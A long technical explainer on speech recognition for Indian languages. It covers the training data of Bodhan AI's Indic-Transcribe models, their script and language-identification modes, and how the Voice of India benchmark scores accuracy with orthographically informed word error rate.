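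A labeller can also leave out the end of a clip. Whisper can write at most 448 tokens for each 30-second window, and *Vividh-ASR*, a paper from Adalat AI, reports that spontaneous speech in Indian languages routinely needs more. Whisper's standard software may then cut the transcript off. A new model trained on such transcripts without filtering would learn to stop early.

### Synthetic speech

To make training audio with text-to-speech, a developer collects written sentences in a language such as Dogri, spells out the numbers as words and has a program read the sentences aloud in several voices. The developer can then add street noise or the muffled sound of a phone line. Because the audio is made from the text, the transcript is correct as long as the program reads it properly. The developer can also choose sentences to fill gaps in the training data, such as drug names, long account numbers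 or English words inside Hindi grammar.

AI4Bharat has used synthetic speech before, in its speech translation dataset BhasaAnuvaad, to imitate the hesitations and slips of real talk. It took material from IndicVoices, its collection of field recordings, had a large language model translate it into formal or colloquial text, and used a text-to-speech program to read the result. Translation models that do well on carefully read sentences often falter on spontaneous speech, and IndiaAI's *AI4Bharat unveils BhasaAnuvaad speech translation dataset in 13 languages* also describes a synthetic test set meant to expose this weakness. AI4Bharat planned a human-edited version of the test set, which suggests that the automatic one needed correction.

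Synthetic voices vary much less than people do. Sankrityayan doesn't identify the program that generated Indic-Transcribe's synthetic audio, but Bodhan AI's own Indic-Speak, for example, has 45 voices, compared with 16,237 speakers in IndicVoices. Each Indic-Speak voice can read several languages but keeps its original accent, so a Hindi voice reads Tamil with a Hindi accent. A recognizer trained mostly on such audio might do well on Hindi-accented Tamil but badly on native speakers from places like Madurai.

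Text-to-speech programs also skip or repeat words, which makes the transcript wrong. Bodhan AI tested Indic-Speak on 30,000 readings of sentences that mix languages. A speech recognizer transcribed the readings, and a language model graded how well they preserved the content. About 93% got the top grade, and 0.7% scored two or lower out of five. The same kind of check could remove many of the bad clips from a training set. But the test measured only content, not whether the accents were realistic.

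Synthetic speech is hardest to produce for the languages with the fewest recordings, because a text-to-speech program needs recordings to learn a language. Indic-Speak covers 22 languages, presumably the scheduled ones, which would leave out Bhili and Bhojpuri. Synthetic speech is probably most useful for languages with enough clean recordings to build a voice but few transcripts of conversation.

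### Field recordings and human transcribers

*IndicVoices* (2024) shows how much work goes into human-labelled speech data. The project involved 1,893 staff, including language experts, local organizers and transcribers. Of its 7,348 hours of recordings, about 74% is one person answering questions unscripted, 17% is conversation between two people, and 9% is reading aloud.

The team set quotas so that the recordings wouldn't come mainly from young graduates in cities. Each of four age groups and each of four education levels, including no schooling, had to make up at least 15% of the speakers. For each language, the team aimed to visit 60% to 80% of the districts where it is the main language. Participants recorded themselves on their own phones in homes, fields and other everyday places. The team also collected some recordings over ordinary telephone lines, because many people on low incomes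 use automated phone services and have no smartphone.

Getting people to talk naturally was harder than finding them. A request to "talk about politics" was too vague, so journalists helped write more personal questions, and linguists simplified them after pilot sessions. In Madurai, nearly everyone asked about a tourist attraction described the Meenakshi Amman Temple, so the team added hints pointing people to less famous places. Participants also acted out calls to taxi and food delivery companies and read made-up banking requests with long numbers and English terms.

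Quality checkers listened to every recording before transcription. The project divided its transcribers into makers, checkers and supercheckers, so that two other people could correct each maker's work. The transcribers followed a two-level guideline for colloquial speech that differs from the formal written language.

When AI4Bharat described the project in 2024, it had transcribed only 1,639 hours, or 22% of the audio, with a median of 73 hours per language. The group was aiming for 20,000 transcribed hours and kept adding to the collection afterwards.

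Human transcripts have typical faults too. A transcriber may replace a dialect form with the standard one without noticing, or spell the same English word differently from a colleague. A model trained on these transcripts may then learn to standardise what people say. Even without a script, someone recording an answer to a stranger's question on a phone is likely to speak more carefully than at home.

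### The earlier datasets and models

AI4Bharat's first models relied heavily on clean speech. In 2023 the group released IndicWhisper, a set of Whisper models fine-tuned on 10,700 hours of public recordings in 12 Indian languages. IndicWhisper had the lowest word error rate on 39 of the 59 tests that AI4Bharat assembled to compare systems, but the tests available at the time contained far more read speech than conversation.

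IndicVoices extended the work to the remaining scheduled languages. The group used it to build IndicASR, which it described as the first speech recognition model for all 22. AI4Bharat's *IndicConformer* describes the later, openly released family of models as India's first open-source system with such wide coverage. On Voice of India, Core makes about half as many errors as Indic Conformer. Better data may account for much of the difference, but Core also has a different decoder, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

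BhasaAnuvaad followed in late 2024, with more than 44,000 hours of audio and 17 million matching pieces of text. AI4Bharat built it from existing datasets, web material and synthetic speech. The dataset pairs speech in one language with text in another, so it could be used to train a transcription model only where the speech also has a transcript in its own language.

Neither the model cards nor Sankrityayan mentions any of these datasets in connection with Indic-Transcribe. It would be surprising if the group had ignored its own recordings, but even complete use of them would account for only a small part of the total:

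| Dataset | Where the audio came from | Hours | As a share of 1.3 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrutilipi | Radio news | 6,457 | 0.5% |
| IndicVoices, all recordings | Fieldwork in 145 districts | 7,348 | 0.57% |
| IndicVoices, transcribed by 2024 | The same | 1,639 | 0.13% |
| BhasaAnuvaad | Existing datasets, the web and synthetic speech | 44,000 | 3.4% |

Together the three datasets come to less than 5% of the training audio, and the true figure would be lower because they overlap. At least 95% must therefore have come from sources Bodhan AI has not disclosed, which could include web recordings or newly generated speech.

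### Why a small share can still matter

If Bodhan AI included all of IndicVoices and picked clips at random, only about one hour in 177 would come from IndicVoices. Developers can usually change this ratio, and one common way is to repeat recordings. Repeating the IndicVoices recordings 20 times would raise their share to about 10%. Developers also commonly save the best data for a separate stage at the end of training.

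Adalat AI, which builds speech recognition for Indian courts, tested how much the kind of data and its order matter. Its 2026 Vividh-ASR experiments used Hindi and Malayalam, with about 37 and 26 hours of test audio. The company sorted the audio into four tiers:

- **Studio:** mostly people reading aloud in good conditions.
- **Broadcast:** fast radio speech from Shrutilipi.
- **Spontaneous:** mostly unscripted speech from IndicVoices.
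- **Noisy:** read speech with artificial noise, which the company kept out of training entirely.

Adalat AI first took AI4Bharat's Malayalam IndicWhisper and trained it further on spontaneous speech. It then started again from Whisper Medium, the original OpenAI model with 769 million parameters, and trained it on studio, broadcast and spontaneous speech together. It tried both approaches at two learning rates. The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the parameters θ to reduce the training error *L*:

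θ_new = θ − η∇*L*

The high rate, 0.0002, was 20 times the low one. These are the word error rates for Malayalam, in percent:

| Model and training | Studio | Broadcast | Spontaneous | Noisy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicWhisper as released | 38.1 | 32.4 | 65.7 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| With more spontaneous speech, low rate | 37.8 | 37.0 | 55.4 | 53.8 | 46.5 |
| With more spontaneous speech, high rate | 35.9 | 43.1 | 41.6 | 51.4 | 42.3 |
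| Original Whisper, all kinds mixed, low rate | 63.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 82.2 | 77.6 |
| Original Whisper, all kinds mixed, high rate | 35.0 | 30.5 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 40.4 |

The released IndicWhisper did far worse on spontaneous speech than on studio recordings. Further training on spontaneous recordings at the high rate cut its errors on spontaneous speech by more than a third, but made it worse on radio and noisy audio, which the overall average doesn't show. Some of the gain may come from the model adapting to IndicVoices, including its spelling conventions, since the training and test recordings share a source.

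Adalat AI then split the training into three stages. Whisper Medium reached 46.1% on spontaneous Malayalam and 39.6% overall when it trained on spontaneous speech first, then broadcast speech, then a mix that brought back studio recordings. The conventional order, from easy to hard, gave 50.9% and 42.7%. Both versions used the highest learning rate first, and reversing the learning-rate schedule made the overall result more than 12 percentage points worse.

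In Hindi the order made almost no difference. Both three-stage versions ended at about 18% error overall, while a single stage with all the data mixed reached 15.7%. Training at the low rate gave 24.4%. Training at the high rate let even Whisper Small, with 244 million parameters, reach 18.7% and beat a 1.5-billion-parameter Hindi model, which had 21.1%.

These experiments support the idea only indirectly, because none of them tested a tiny share of human-labelled data within a million hours of weaker data. They do show that a model's results on conversation can change a great deal depending on the type of speech it is trained on, the order of training and the learning rate. The missing details about Indic-Transcribe's data proportions and training stages could therefore matter as much as the total of 1.3 million hours.

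Adalat AI attributes the failure of the low learning rate to Whisper's decoder, which had learned strong patterns from English and other well-resourced languages that small updates couldn't undo. Indic-Transcribe's decoder was new and had no such patterns, so the result may not apply to it.

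## Scripts, mixed languages and language identification

A speech recognizer learns its spelling from its training transcripts. For Indian languages those transcripts often disagree, because one spoken sentence can have several correct written forms. Bodhan AI illustrates this with the Hindi for "I uploaded three files at five o'clock yesterday", which Flex can write in three ways. Each of the last three columns, read from top to bottom, is one version of the sentence:

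| Meaning | Native script | Mixed script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, yesterday | मैंने कल | मैंने कल | maine kal |
| at five o'clock | पांच बजे | 5 बजे | 5 baje |
| three files | तीन फाइल्स | 3 files | 3 files |
| uploaded | अपलोड कीं | upload कीं | upload kin |

The native-script version writes numbers as words and English words in Devanagari, while the other two use digits and Latin letters instead. All three are readable, and the best choice depends on who or what will read the transcript. A school may want everything in Devanagari, while the mixed form may suit an office chat app. Some software accepts only Latin letters. Sarvam AI's *sarvam audio* makes the same point about a competing product, noting that some applications need English words in Roman script and others in the native script, so one fixed format can't serve both.

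### Several spellings in one script

Spelling can vary even within one script. Hindi writers spell "five" as पांच or पाँच, and "files" as फाइल्स or, with a dot under the first letter, फ़ाइल्स. If digits and Latin letters are also allowed, the example has three forms of "five", two of "three", three of "files" and two of "upload", so this one short sentence can be written in 36 ways. Bodhan AI's own Flex card has फाइल्स in one place and फाइलें, with a Hindi plural ending, in another. The two words also sound different, so they can't both be exact transcripts of the same recording.

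Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, measured how much two acceptable transcripts of the same speech can differ. They ran an earlier Canary model, which they had fine-tuned for 22 Indian languages, on recordings from IndicVoices. Experienced transcribers then corrected the output but left valid spellings alone. The corrected transcripts had an average word error rate of 20.4% when compared with the original human transcripts. Some of that difference came from mistakes in the originals and unclear audio rather than from spelling.

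English words cause much of the spelling variation, since many have five or more spellings in Indian scripts. Other differences come from vowel signs, regional pronunciation, and compounds that writers may join or split.

### How Flex chooses the form

The decoder's prompt controls the form of the output. Hugging Face's *Canary* (2026) lists nine slots in the base model's prompt. Two mark the start of the context and the transcript, and the others set the emotion, source language, target language, punctuation, inverse text normalization, timestamps and speaker labels. Inverse text normalization (ITN) turns spoken forms into written ones, such as "five" into "5". Canary transcribes when the source and target languages match and translates when they differ.

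Flex also has a task token for the transcription mode, but Bodhan AI doesn't say which slot holds it. Canary's ITN slot would be a natural place, though the tenth token in Indic-Transcribe's prompt could also be used.

With *m* for the mode token and *ℓ* for the language token, the decoder computes the probability of each new token as

P(*yₜ* | *m*, *ℓ*, *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*, *x*)

where *x* is the audio. Suppose the decoder has written the number three and the next sound is "files". With the native-script token in the prompt, the pieces that spell फाइल्स should get most of the probability. With the mixed-script token, the Latin piece "files" should get it. The encoder's vectors are the same in both cases. For the decoder to learn this, its training data must have contained transcripts in each form, labelled with the matching token. Bodhan AI hasn't said how it made them, but it probably converted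 many of them automatically, since few existing datasets have all three.

Each mode runs the decoder separately, so the three outputs for one clip can differ in their words as well as their spelling. If a word is unclear, Flex might write *paanch* ("five") in one mode and *paas* ("near") in another. A developer who needs matching transcripts in two scripts would do better to transcribe once and convert the text to the second script.

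Without such a control, the script can change unpredictably. In *Code Switched and Code Mixed Speech Recognition for Indic languages* (2022), the same English words appeared in the training data sometimes in Latin letters and sometimes in Hindi or Bengali script, and the resulting models could output either. Counting either script as correct lowered one model's average error rate from 26.5% to 25.3%. GDELT Project's *Transcribing 2.5M Hours Of TV News* describes large speech models that switch between native script and several styles of romanization while one person is talking. A person can still read such a transcript, but a keyword search misses every occurrence in a form the user didn't type.

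### Numbers, Latin letters and borrowed words

Bodhan AI warns that mixed-script mode will sometimes get numbers wrong because ITN is ambiguous. In Hindi, for example, *do* means both "two" and "give", so only the first *do* in *mujhe do file do* ("give me two files") should become a digit. *Do-chaar din* is literally "two-four days" but means "a few days", so "24 days" and "2 4 days" would both be wrong. *Dhai* means "two and a half", but it becomes 2:30 when followed by the word for "o'clock" and 250 when followed by the word for "hundred".

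For production use, Bodhan AI recommends native-script mode followed by the developer's own ITN. This makes sense because the developer often has context that the model lacks. A banking app that has just asked for an account number can safely turn "five six eight four nine" into 56849, while the same words in a cricket story might be five separate scores. Native script also keeps the spoken words, so the developer can fix a bad conversion without going back to the audio.

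Mixed mode also ties digits to Latin spelling of English words, so none of Flex's three modes can write numbers as digits and "files" in Devanagari. Sarvam AI shows this combination for its Saaras model, which writes मेरा फोन नंबर है ("my phone number is") in Devanagari followed by a ten-digit number. Saaras's verbatim format instead writes the number in words, with "zero" in Latin letters among Hindi number words.

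Romanized mode has no standard spelling. Flex's *kin*, the last word of the example, could equally be spelled *keen*, and many people would type *ki*. Everyday romanization also merges sounds that Devanagari separates, so *dal* can stand for दाल (lentils) or डाल (branch). *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) reports that romanization makes Hindi and Urdu text hard to tell apart, although the two languages are usually written in different scripts.

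Bodhan AI suggests romanized output for search indexing and keyword spotting, but queries must then follow the same spelling convention as the transcripts. Someone who types *keen* won't find *kin* unless the search engine also matches similar spellings. Converting queries and transcripts with the same tool is sounder.

Writing English words in native script means fitting English sounds into Indian letters. In the reference transcripts for the Voice of India test, the English word "use" appears as यूज़, यूज and "use". Recovering the English spelling afterwards can be difficult. For example, बस is both the English word "bus" and a common Hindi word for "enough", so a converter needs the rest of the sentence to tell them apart. Even when the meaning is clear, it may be unclear whether "bus" still counts as an English word after generations of use in Hindi.

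Kashmiri, Sindhi and Manipuri can each be written in two scripts. Bodhan AI describes no setting for choosing the script, so users can't tell in advance which one they will get.

### Choosing between Core and Flex

Core writes only in native script. Bodhan AI advertises it for code-mixed speech, meaning that it recognizes English words in a Hindi sentence and spells them in Devanagari. It writes numbers as words.

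Core is the better choice for native script, because Flex's recommended native-script mode produces the same kind of transcript with more errors. Flex's main advantages are its other two modes and the two extra languages it supports. Sankrityayan similarly recommends Flex when a product needs a particular transcript format.

The developers don't explain why Core is more accurate, but one likely reason is that Flex has to learn more with the same number of parameters. Core maps a given pronunciation of "files" to a few Devanagari spellings, while Flex must also learn when to write the word in Latin letters. If both versions had the same amount of training, Flex would also have had less training on native script.

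The training data may matter more. If software produced the mixed and romanized transcripts, Flex was also trained on the software's conversion errors. Core may also have had an extra round of training on cleaner recordings. The gap between the versions is widest for Bhojpuri and Maithili, two languages close to Hindi, and it would probably be more even across languages if handling several scripts were the only cause. Bodhan AI also doesn't state which mode it used to score Flex. A fair test would train two copies of the model on the same audio, one with native transcripts only and one with all three forms, but nobody has published one.

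### Identifying the language

The prompt needs a language token, and a user who doesn't know the language can leave it out. Both versions then identify the language themselves. Bodhan AI says this costs one decoder step and no second encoder pass, but doesn't give the exact procedure. It probably works like this:

1. The encoder processes the clip as usual.
2. The decoder receives the prompt up to the language slot and scores every token that could come next.
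3. The software keeps only the scores of the language tokens and converts them into probabilities.
4. The most probable language goes into the prompt, and the decoder writes the transcript.

If *z_ℓ* is the score for language *ℓ*, and *L* is the set of supported languages, the third step is

P(*ℓ* | *x*) = exp(*z_ℓ*) / Σₖ∈L exp(*zₖ*)

The encoder never receives the language label, so it produces the same vectors for a recording whether the label is Tamil or Hindi, and the decoder can reuse them. A separate language identification model would first have to process the audio with its own encoder. Other developers use similar tokens, such as the language and dialect tokens that the models in *Building Robust and Scalable Multilingual ASR for Indian Languages* (2025) have at the start of the text.

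The software can also return ranked language probabilities. In Bodhan AI's sample output, these are 0.9812 for Tamil, 0.0104 for Malayalam and 0.0031 for Kannada, so the model strongly favours Tamil for that one clip. The 0.9812 would mean a 98% chance of being correct only if the model were well calibrated, so that it was right in about nine out of ten cases where it gave a probability of 0.9. Bodhan AI hasn't published a test of the model's calibration.

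Ranked probabilities are most useful for languages that sound alike. Suppose the model gives Hindi 0.55 and Urdu 0.45 for every clip in a batch of everyday conversation. An app that used only the top answer would label every clip Hindi, including the Urdu ones. With the full list, it could detect that each decision was close and ask the user which language it is.

### How often it is right

Bodhan AI publishes accuracy figures for eight languages in Flex:

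| Language | Accuracy | Usual script |
|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | 0.98 | Malayalam |
| Tamil | 0.98 | Tamil |
| Kannada | 0.96 | Kannada |
| Bengali | 0.96 | Bengali |
| Urdu | 0.49 | Perso-Arabic |
| Maithili | 0.36 | Devanagari |
| Hindi | 0.26 | Devanagari |
| Bhojpuri | 0.05 | Devanagari |

If these are shares of clips, Flex misidentifies 19 out of 20 Bhojpuri clips, which is barely better than guessing at random among 27 languages. Bodhan AI explains that Flex mistakes each of the four weak languages for a close neighbour.

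Oddly, Flex gives about three-quarters of Hindi clips some other label. If it labelled nearly everything from northern India as Hindi, Hindi would score high and its neighbours low. On the Core card, by contrast, Bodhan AI says that Bhojpuri, Maithili and Urdu get labelled as Hindi, but gives no figures. Flex may be labelling Hindi clips as Haryanvi and Chhattisgarhi, the two labels that Core lacks, or as Urdu. Whatever the cause, Flex's figures aren't a reliable guide to Core.

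Other speech models have trouble with the same languages. *A Comparative Study of Pre-trained Speech Encoders and Training Objectives* (Basu, J and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers trained to recognize 42 languages, using ten hours of speech from each. One used a FastConformer encoder, the same type as Indic-Transcribe's but about half the size, that had already been trained on more than 60 Indian languages. It correctly identified 84% of clips in the Dravidian family, which includes Tamil and Malayalam, but only 48% in the group that includes Hindi, Urdu and Bhojpuri. It labelled almost all the Urdu clips as Hindi. A classifier with OpenAI's Whisper encoder reached 59% on that group and distinguished Urdu somewhat better.

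Everyday Hindi and Urdu have the same sounds and differ mainly in script and formal vocabulary, so even a perfect listener may be unable to tell them apart in a short clip. Bhojpuri has more distinctive grammar and vocabulary, so Flex's score of 0.05 leaves more room for improvement.

Bodhan AI doesn't say which recordings it used to get its figures, and the choice of recordings can change the results a lot. Basu and colleagues' FastConformer classifier, with its encoder left unchanged, scored 94% on 13 languages from FLEURS, a set of read sentences, but 67% on the 42 languages of Vaani, which has natural speech. The Vaani test was harder partly because the classifier had more languages to tell apart.

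### When the guess is wrong

If someone sends Flex an Urdu clip without a language label and the model identifies it as Hindi, the Hindi token goes into the prompt and the decoder writes Devanagari. Every word may match the sound, but a reader who knows only the Urdu script can't read the transcript. A search in Urdu script finds nothing, and a scoring program that uses Urdu-script references counts every word as wrong.

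Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026) includes a nine-second clip that Scribe v2, a competing model from ElevenLabs, transcribed in Devanagari instead of Urdu script. The opening words, *kar lo, kar lo* ("do it, do it"), are کر لو کر لو in the Urdu reference and कर लो कर लो in Scribe v2's transcript. The word error rate was 108.3%, although the model had recognized most of the words. It exceeded 100% because the transcript also had extra words.

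This happened in 955 of 13,739 Urdu segments (6.95%), which accounted for 52.3% of Scribe v2's Urdu word errors. Nearly every word in these segments counted as wrong, and the segments tended to be long. When Josh Talks converted them to Urdu script without correcting anything else, the model's Urdu error rate fell by 7.62 percentage points, from 17.9% to about 10.3%.

Scribe v2 made more script errors on longer Urdu segments, choosing Devanagari for 0.86% of those under three seconds and 18.64% of those over 14 seconds. In five other languages, including Gujarati and Punjabi, wrong scripts became rarer as segments got longer, as one would expect if short clips contained too little evidence. Gemini 3 Pro wrote none of the affected Urdu segments in the wrong script, and Saaras V3 only 0.3%, so the audio did not cause the errors.

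Flex could make many more errors on Urdu without a language label. Its identification accuracy for Urdu is 0.49, so it would misidentify 51% of clips. If all of those came out in Devanagari with every word counted as wrong, and the rest had Flex's benchmark error rate of 5.6%, the combined rate would be about 54%. This estimate is rough because the identification figure comes from an unnamed test and some misidentified clips might be labelled as another language written in Perso-Arabic script.

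Converting the script repairs only some of these mistakes. In the five other languages, it lowered Scribe v2's error rate by no more than 0.44 points, because the model had also misrecognized the words. Even for Urdu, conversion takes more than swapping letters, since Urdu has several letters for the sound "z" and the correct one depends on the word.

Confusing Bhojpuri with Hindi is harder to notice because both use Devanagari. The decoder may replace Bhojpuri words with similar Hindi ones and produce a fluent sentence the speaker didn't say. A similar error appears in one of Josh Talks' samples, where a Bhojpuri speaker mentions Maithili and the city of Darbhanga, and Scribe v2 writes Hindi for "yes, that's why I'm saying". Josh Talks doesn't trace that error to language identification, but in the Voice of India study, Bhogale and colleagues attributed error rates above 100% in other systems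 partly to failed language detection. GPT-4o mini Transcribe had an error rate of 296% in Gujarati.

Scribe v2 also replaced English words in Indian speech with words in unrelated languages. For example, it wrote part of "provide" in Chinese and the first syllable of "objection" in Cyrillic letters. Josh Talks found such substitutions in 403 segments, or 0.14% of the test. Indic-Transcribe probably can't do this. Its vocabulary was built for Indian languages and English, so it is unlikely to contain Chinese or Cyrillic characters, and the model has no byte fallback to produce them.

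### Limiting the choices or supplying the language

A developer who knows which languages to expect can give the software a list of allowed ones. A Chennai helpline that handles only Tamil and English could use this to keep the software from misidentifying speech as Malayalam. Bodhan AI also supplies a list of recommended languages, but the Core card doesn't show which ones are on it.

The software must choose a language from the list, even if the speaker is using a different one. Suppose a Marathi clip gets probabilities of 0.96 for Marathi, 0.03 for Hindi, 0.003 for Bengali and 0.002 for Tamil, but the developer has allowed only the last three. The software picks Hindi. If it also rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, Hindi rises to 0.03 / 0.035, or about 0.86, which makes a weak second choice look like a confident answer. Hindi and Marathi both use Devanagari, so the transcript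 may look normal at first. The app could catch this error by first running identification without the filter and setting aside any clip whose top language isn't on the list.

Bodhan AI mainly advises supplying the language whenever it is known. An app can take it from the user's settings or a choice in a phone menu. The supplied language always overrides the model's prediction. This prevents the Urdu mistake, but a wrong label forces the wrong language. Location alone is therefore a risky source, since many people live outside the region where their language is common.

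The software can return its own language prediction alongside the supplied label, so a developer can look for disagreements. If Flex's published figures hold, the prediction would differ from a correct label about 2% of the time for Tamil and about 74% of the time for Hindi, so a mismatch is worth checking for Tamil but is much less informative for Hindi.

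## How accuracy is measured

Bodhan AI scores Indic-Transcribe on Voice of India, the closed test set of Indian telephone speech, using a form of word error rate (WER) that accepts alternative spellings.

### Word error rate

To calculate WER, a program compares the model's transcript with a reference transcript that people have checked against the audio. It counts substitutions (*S*), where the model wrote a different word, deletions (*D*), where it left a word out, and insertions (*I*), where it added one. With *N* words in the reference:

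WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

The two transcripts can usually be lined up in several ways, and the program uses the alignment with the fewest errors. There is no limit on insertions, so the error rate can exceed 100%. If a speaker says only *haan* ("yes") and the model writes four wrong words, the one substitution and three insertions give an error rate of 400%.

The formula assumes that every word has one correct spelling. Take an invented example, the Hindi for "The doctor showed me the new report yesterday", with both English words in Devanagari in the reference:

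| Meaning | Reference | Model's output | Ordinary WER | Latin spellings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | डॉक्टर | doctor | Error | Correct |
| (subject marker) | ने | ने | Correct | Correct |
| yesterday | कल | कल | Correct | Correct |
| to me | मुझे | मुझे | Correct | Correct |
| new | नई | कई ("several") | Error | Error |
| report | रिपोर्ट | report | Error | Correct |
| showed | दिखाई | दिखाई | Correct | Correct |
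| (past tense) | थी | थी | Correct | Correct |
| **Total** | | | **3/8 = 37.5%** | **1/8 = 12.5%** |

The model misheard one word, but ordinary WER triples the error rate because of two spellings that any Hindi reader would accept.

Spaces cause a similar problem. If the reference has "passbook" and the model writes "pass book", the program counts a substitution and an insertion, which makes two errors for one correct word. Manohar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCRIBE* that this inflates error rates for languages that build long words by joining shorter ones.

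One remedy is to apply the same formula to characters instead of words, but Bhogale and colleagues object that a single wrong character can force someone using an Indian-language keyboard to retype the whole word. Another is to collect several independent transcripts of each clip and score the model's output against the closest one. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) has three for each Hindi clip. Extra transcripts are expensive, and three can still miss most of the possible combinations of spellings.

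### How OI-WER works

Orthographically informed word error rate (OI-WER) replaces the single reference transcript with a lattice, a row of slots that each contain the accepted ways to write one word or short phrase.

The first step is to list the variants. A lattice for the example could be:

[डॉक्टर, doctor] [ने] [कल] [मुझे] [नई, नयी] [रिपोर्ट, report] [दिखाई, दिखायी] [थी]

These 12 entries cover 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of the sentence. Real lattices can be much larger. In an example from Josh Talks, the actor Amitabh Bachchan's first name has six spellings and his surname has eight, which makes 48 combinations. The lists also cover different ways of writing numbers.

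The second step is to find the path through the lattice that best matches the model's output. Let *D*(*l*, *n*) be the smallest number of errors when the first *l* slots are matched with the first *n* output words. One way to write the calculation is:

*D*(*l*, *n*) = min [ *D*(*l* − 1, *n* − *k*) + *d*(*v*, last *k* of the *n* words) ]

Here *v* is any accepted form in slot *l*, *k* is the number of output words the program matches to it (from 0 to *n*), and *d* is the ordinary count of substitutions, deletions and insertions. The program tries every *v* and *k* and keeps the smallest total. It starts from *D*(0, *n*) = *n*, because with no slots every output word is an insertion. Allowing *k* to vary lets "pass book" match a slot that lists both "passbook" and "pass book".

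The third step is to divide the remaining errors by the number of reference words. In the example, कई is the only remaining error, so OI-WER is 12.5%. For the actor's name, "Amitabh Bachchan" in Latin letters has an OI-WER of 0%, but one system's output, "I am David Chen", still counts as wrong.

The lattice is fixed before scoring, so the same transcript always gets the same score. Voice of India's official scoring program, *voi_oiwer*, is open source. Anyone can use it on their own recordings if they prepare the lattices.

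### What it does to the scores

Bhogale and colleagues first tried OI-WER on their adapted Canary model's transcripts of IndicVoices recordings. OI-WER was 6.3 percentage points lower than ordinary WER on average, but the difference varied widely by language. The error rate for Malayalam was 30.1% by WER and 16.0% by OI-WER, while the rates for Gujarati were 14.6% and 9.7%.

The choice of metric also changes comparisons between models. On Tamil, Bhogale and colleagues found that Canary led Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 17.4 points on ordinary WER but by only 4.3 on OI-WER, so most of the apparent lead came from spelling.

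OI-WER figures aren't comparable with ordinary WER. Bodhan AI names the metric correctly on the Core card but labels the same figures "Word Error Rate (WER)" on the Flex card. A reader who compared them with another model's ordinary WER would overestimate Indic-Transcribe's accuracy.

OI-WER was still 6.9 points higher on average than the error rate based on transcribers' corrections to Canary's output. Bhogale and colleagues attribute the gap to audio with more than one plausible reading. The correction-based rate may also be too low, since someone correcting a finished transcript is likely to leave plausible words unchanged.

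### Who decides what counts as correct

For that first study, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed variants and 61 native-speaking transcribers edited the lists. Scores with and without the human edits were strongly correlated across 40,300 recordings (R² = 0.89), and Bhogale and colleagues concluded that the automatic lists could replace the edited ones. But a strong correlation doesn't rule out lists that accept too many variants, because lowering every score by a similar amount would leave the correlation high.

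Voice of India depends more on automation. In the benchmark paper, Bhogale and colleagues say they gave Gemini 3 Flash the human transcript and every tested system's output, and asked it for all valid substitutions. The same model then removed bad suggestions. People reviewed only passages where at least four of the eight best systems agreed on wording that was missing from the lattice and software judged that wording to be far in meaning from the reference.

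Josh Talks describes much more human work, with native-speaking linguists building the lattice and reviewers approving, pruning or extending it before use. Khapra likewise says in Josh Talks' August report on ElevenLabs that "we manually curated multiple spelling variants". The paper gives the most specific procedure, though the process may have changed after April. Indic Conformer's Hindi error rate fell from 8.2% in April to 6.5% in the August report, on what appears to be the same audio. Longer lists of spelling variants could explain the drop, and scores from different months shouldn't be compared directly.

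Building the lists from the systems' own output may also help those systems, because their unusual spellings may be accepted. Indic-Transcribe was not among the 14 systems in the paper, so it may have been at a slight disadvantage.

The same research group later built *Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for all 22 scheduled languages. They warn that a language model may invent spellings nobody uses, so they took candidates from speech recognizers instead and had 133 annotators review the lists. This gave 1.5 accepted forms per word, compared with about 2.4 in the first OI-WER study. The recordings differ between the studies, so the review method may not explain the whole gap.

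### Whether a generous list hides mistakes

Scoring against a lattice, which accepts alternative words in the same slot, does hide some recognition errors. A Hindi lattice published by Josh Talks accepts both है ("is") and हैं ("are") in one slot, and both हमारे and हमारी, forms of "our" with different grammatical gender, in another. These are grammatical differences, but a model that mishears the ending is not penalized. Josh Talks also treats formal and colloquial words, such as वे and वो for "they", as interchangeable.

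The benchmark also makes half-words and hesitations optional. It does the same for some faint sounds that the human transcribers left out but at least four systems transcribed. This suits users who want a readable transcript, but is less suitable for a court or a linguist, who may need the exact words.

The scoring accepts English words in either script, so "doctor" and डॉक्टर count equally. A low score therefore doesn't show that Core reliably keeps to native script.

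Systems still often write words in forms that the lists don't include. Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (2026) examines about 184,000 spoken English loanwords in eight languages. Microsoft's system wrote 29% of them in a form that the lattice didn't accept, compared with 10% to 14% for the other systems tested.

The lists may sometimes be too strict. Microsoft's system usually wrote "design" in Hindi as डिज़ैन, with the wrong vowel in the second syllable. Many readers would recognize the word, but OI-WER counts the whole word as wrong.

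A larger limitation, which OI-WER shares with ordinary WER, is that it counts every error equally, so dropping a "not" counts the same as dropping a harmless "well". Josh Talks found that Microsoft's system dropped 6% of the 45,008 negations in the test, while the best competitor dropped 1%. In one clip, the speaker said that people can't give even a little attention to something, but the transcript left out the "not" and reversed the meaning.

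### How Voice of India was built

Josh Talks and AI4Bharat launched the benchmark in February 2026 (The Mainstream, *Global AI systems face challenges understanding Indian languages and dialects*, 2026). It contains 536 hours of speech in 306,230 clips, recorded from 36,691 speakers of 15 languages. The speakers come from 675 districts, which the team grouped by similar dialect into 139 regional clusters.

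The telephone conversations are unscripted, but Josh Talks arranged them. It recruited people from its online community, tested their familiarity with the language and paid them. Pairs of speakers then talked through an online platform about an assigned topic, such as travel or education, with follow-up questions to keep them going. Many used cheap smartphones on unstable connections. The speech should be more natural than reading aloud, but the speakers knew they were being recorded, and none were making real calls, such as an angry customer trying to cancel a train ticket.

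Software cut the conversations at silences into clips of up to 30 seconds. Two language identification programs then removed clips that seemed to be in the wrong language, leaving about 1,000 hours per language. Another program discarded clips with poor sound. The language filter may have removed some strong dialects and speech that heavily mixes languages, which such programs often misidentify. Josh Talks reports keeping few noisy clips, typically 3% to 7% per language, so the overall scores are weak evidence for Bodhan AI's claims about crowded markets.

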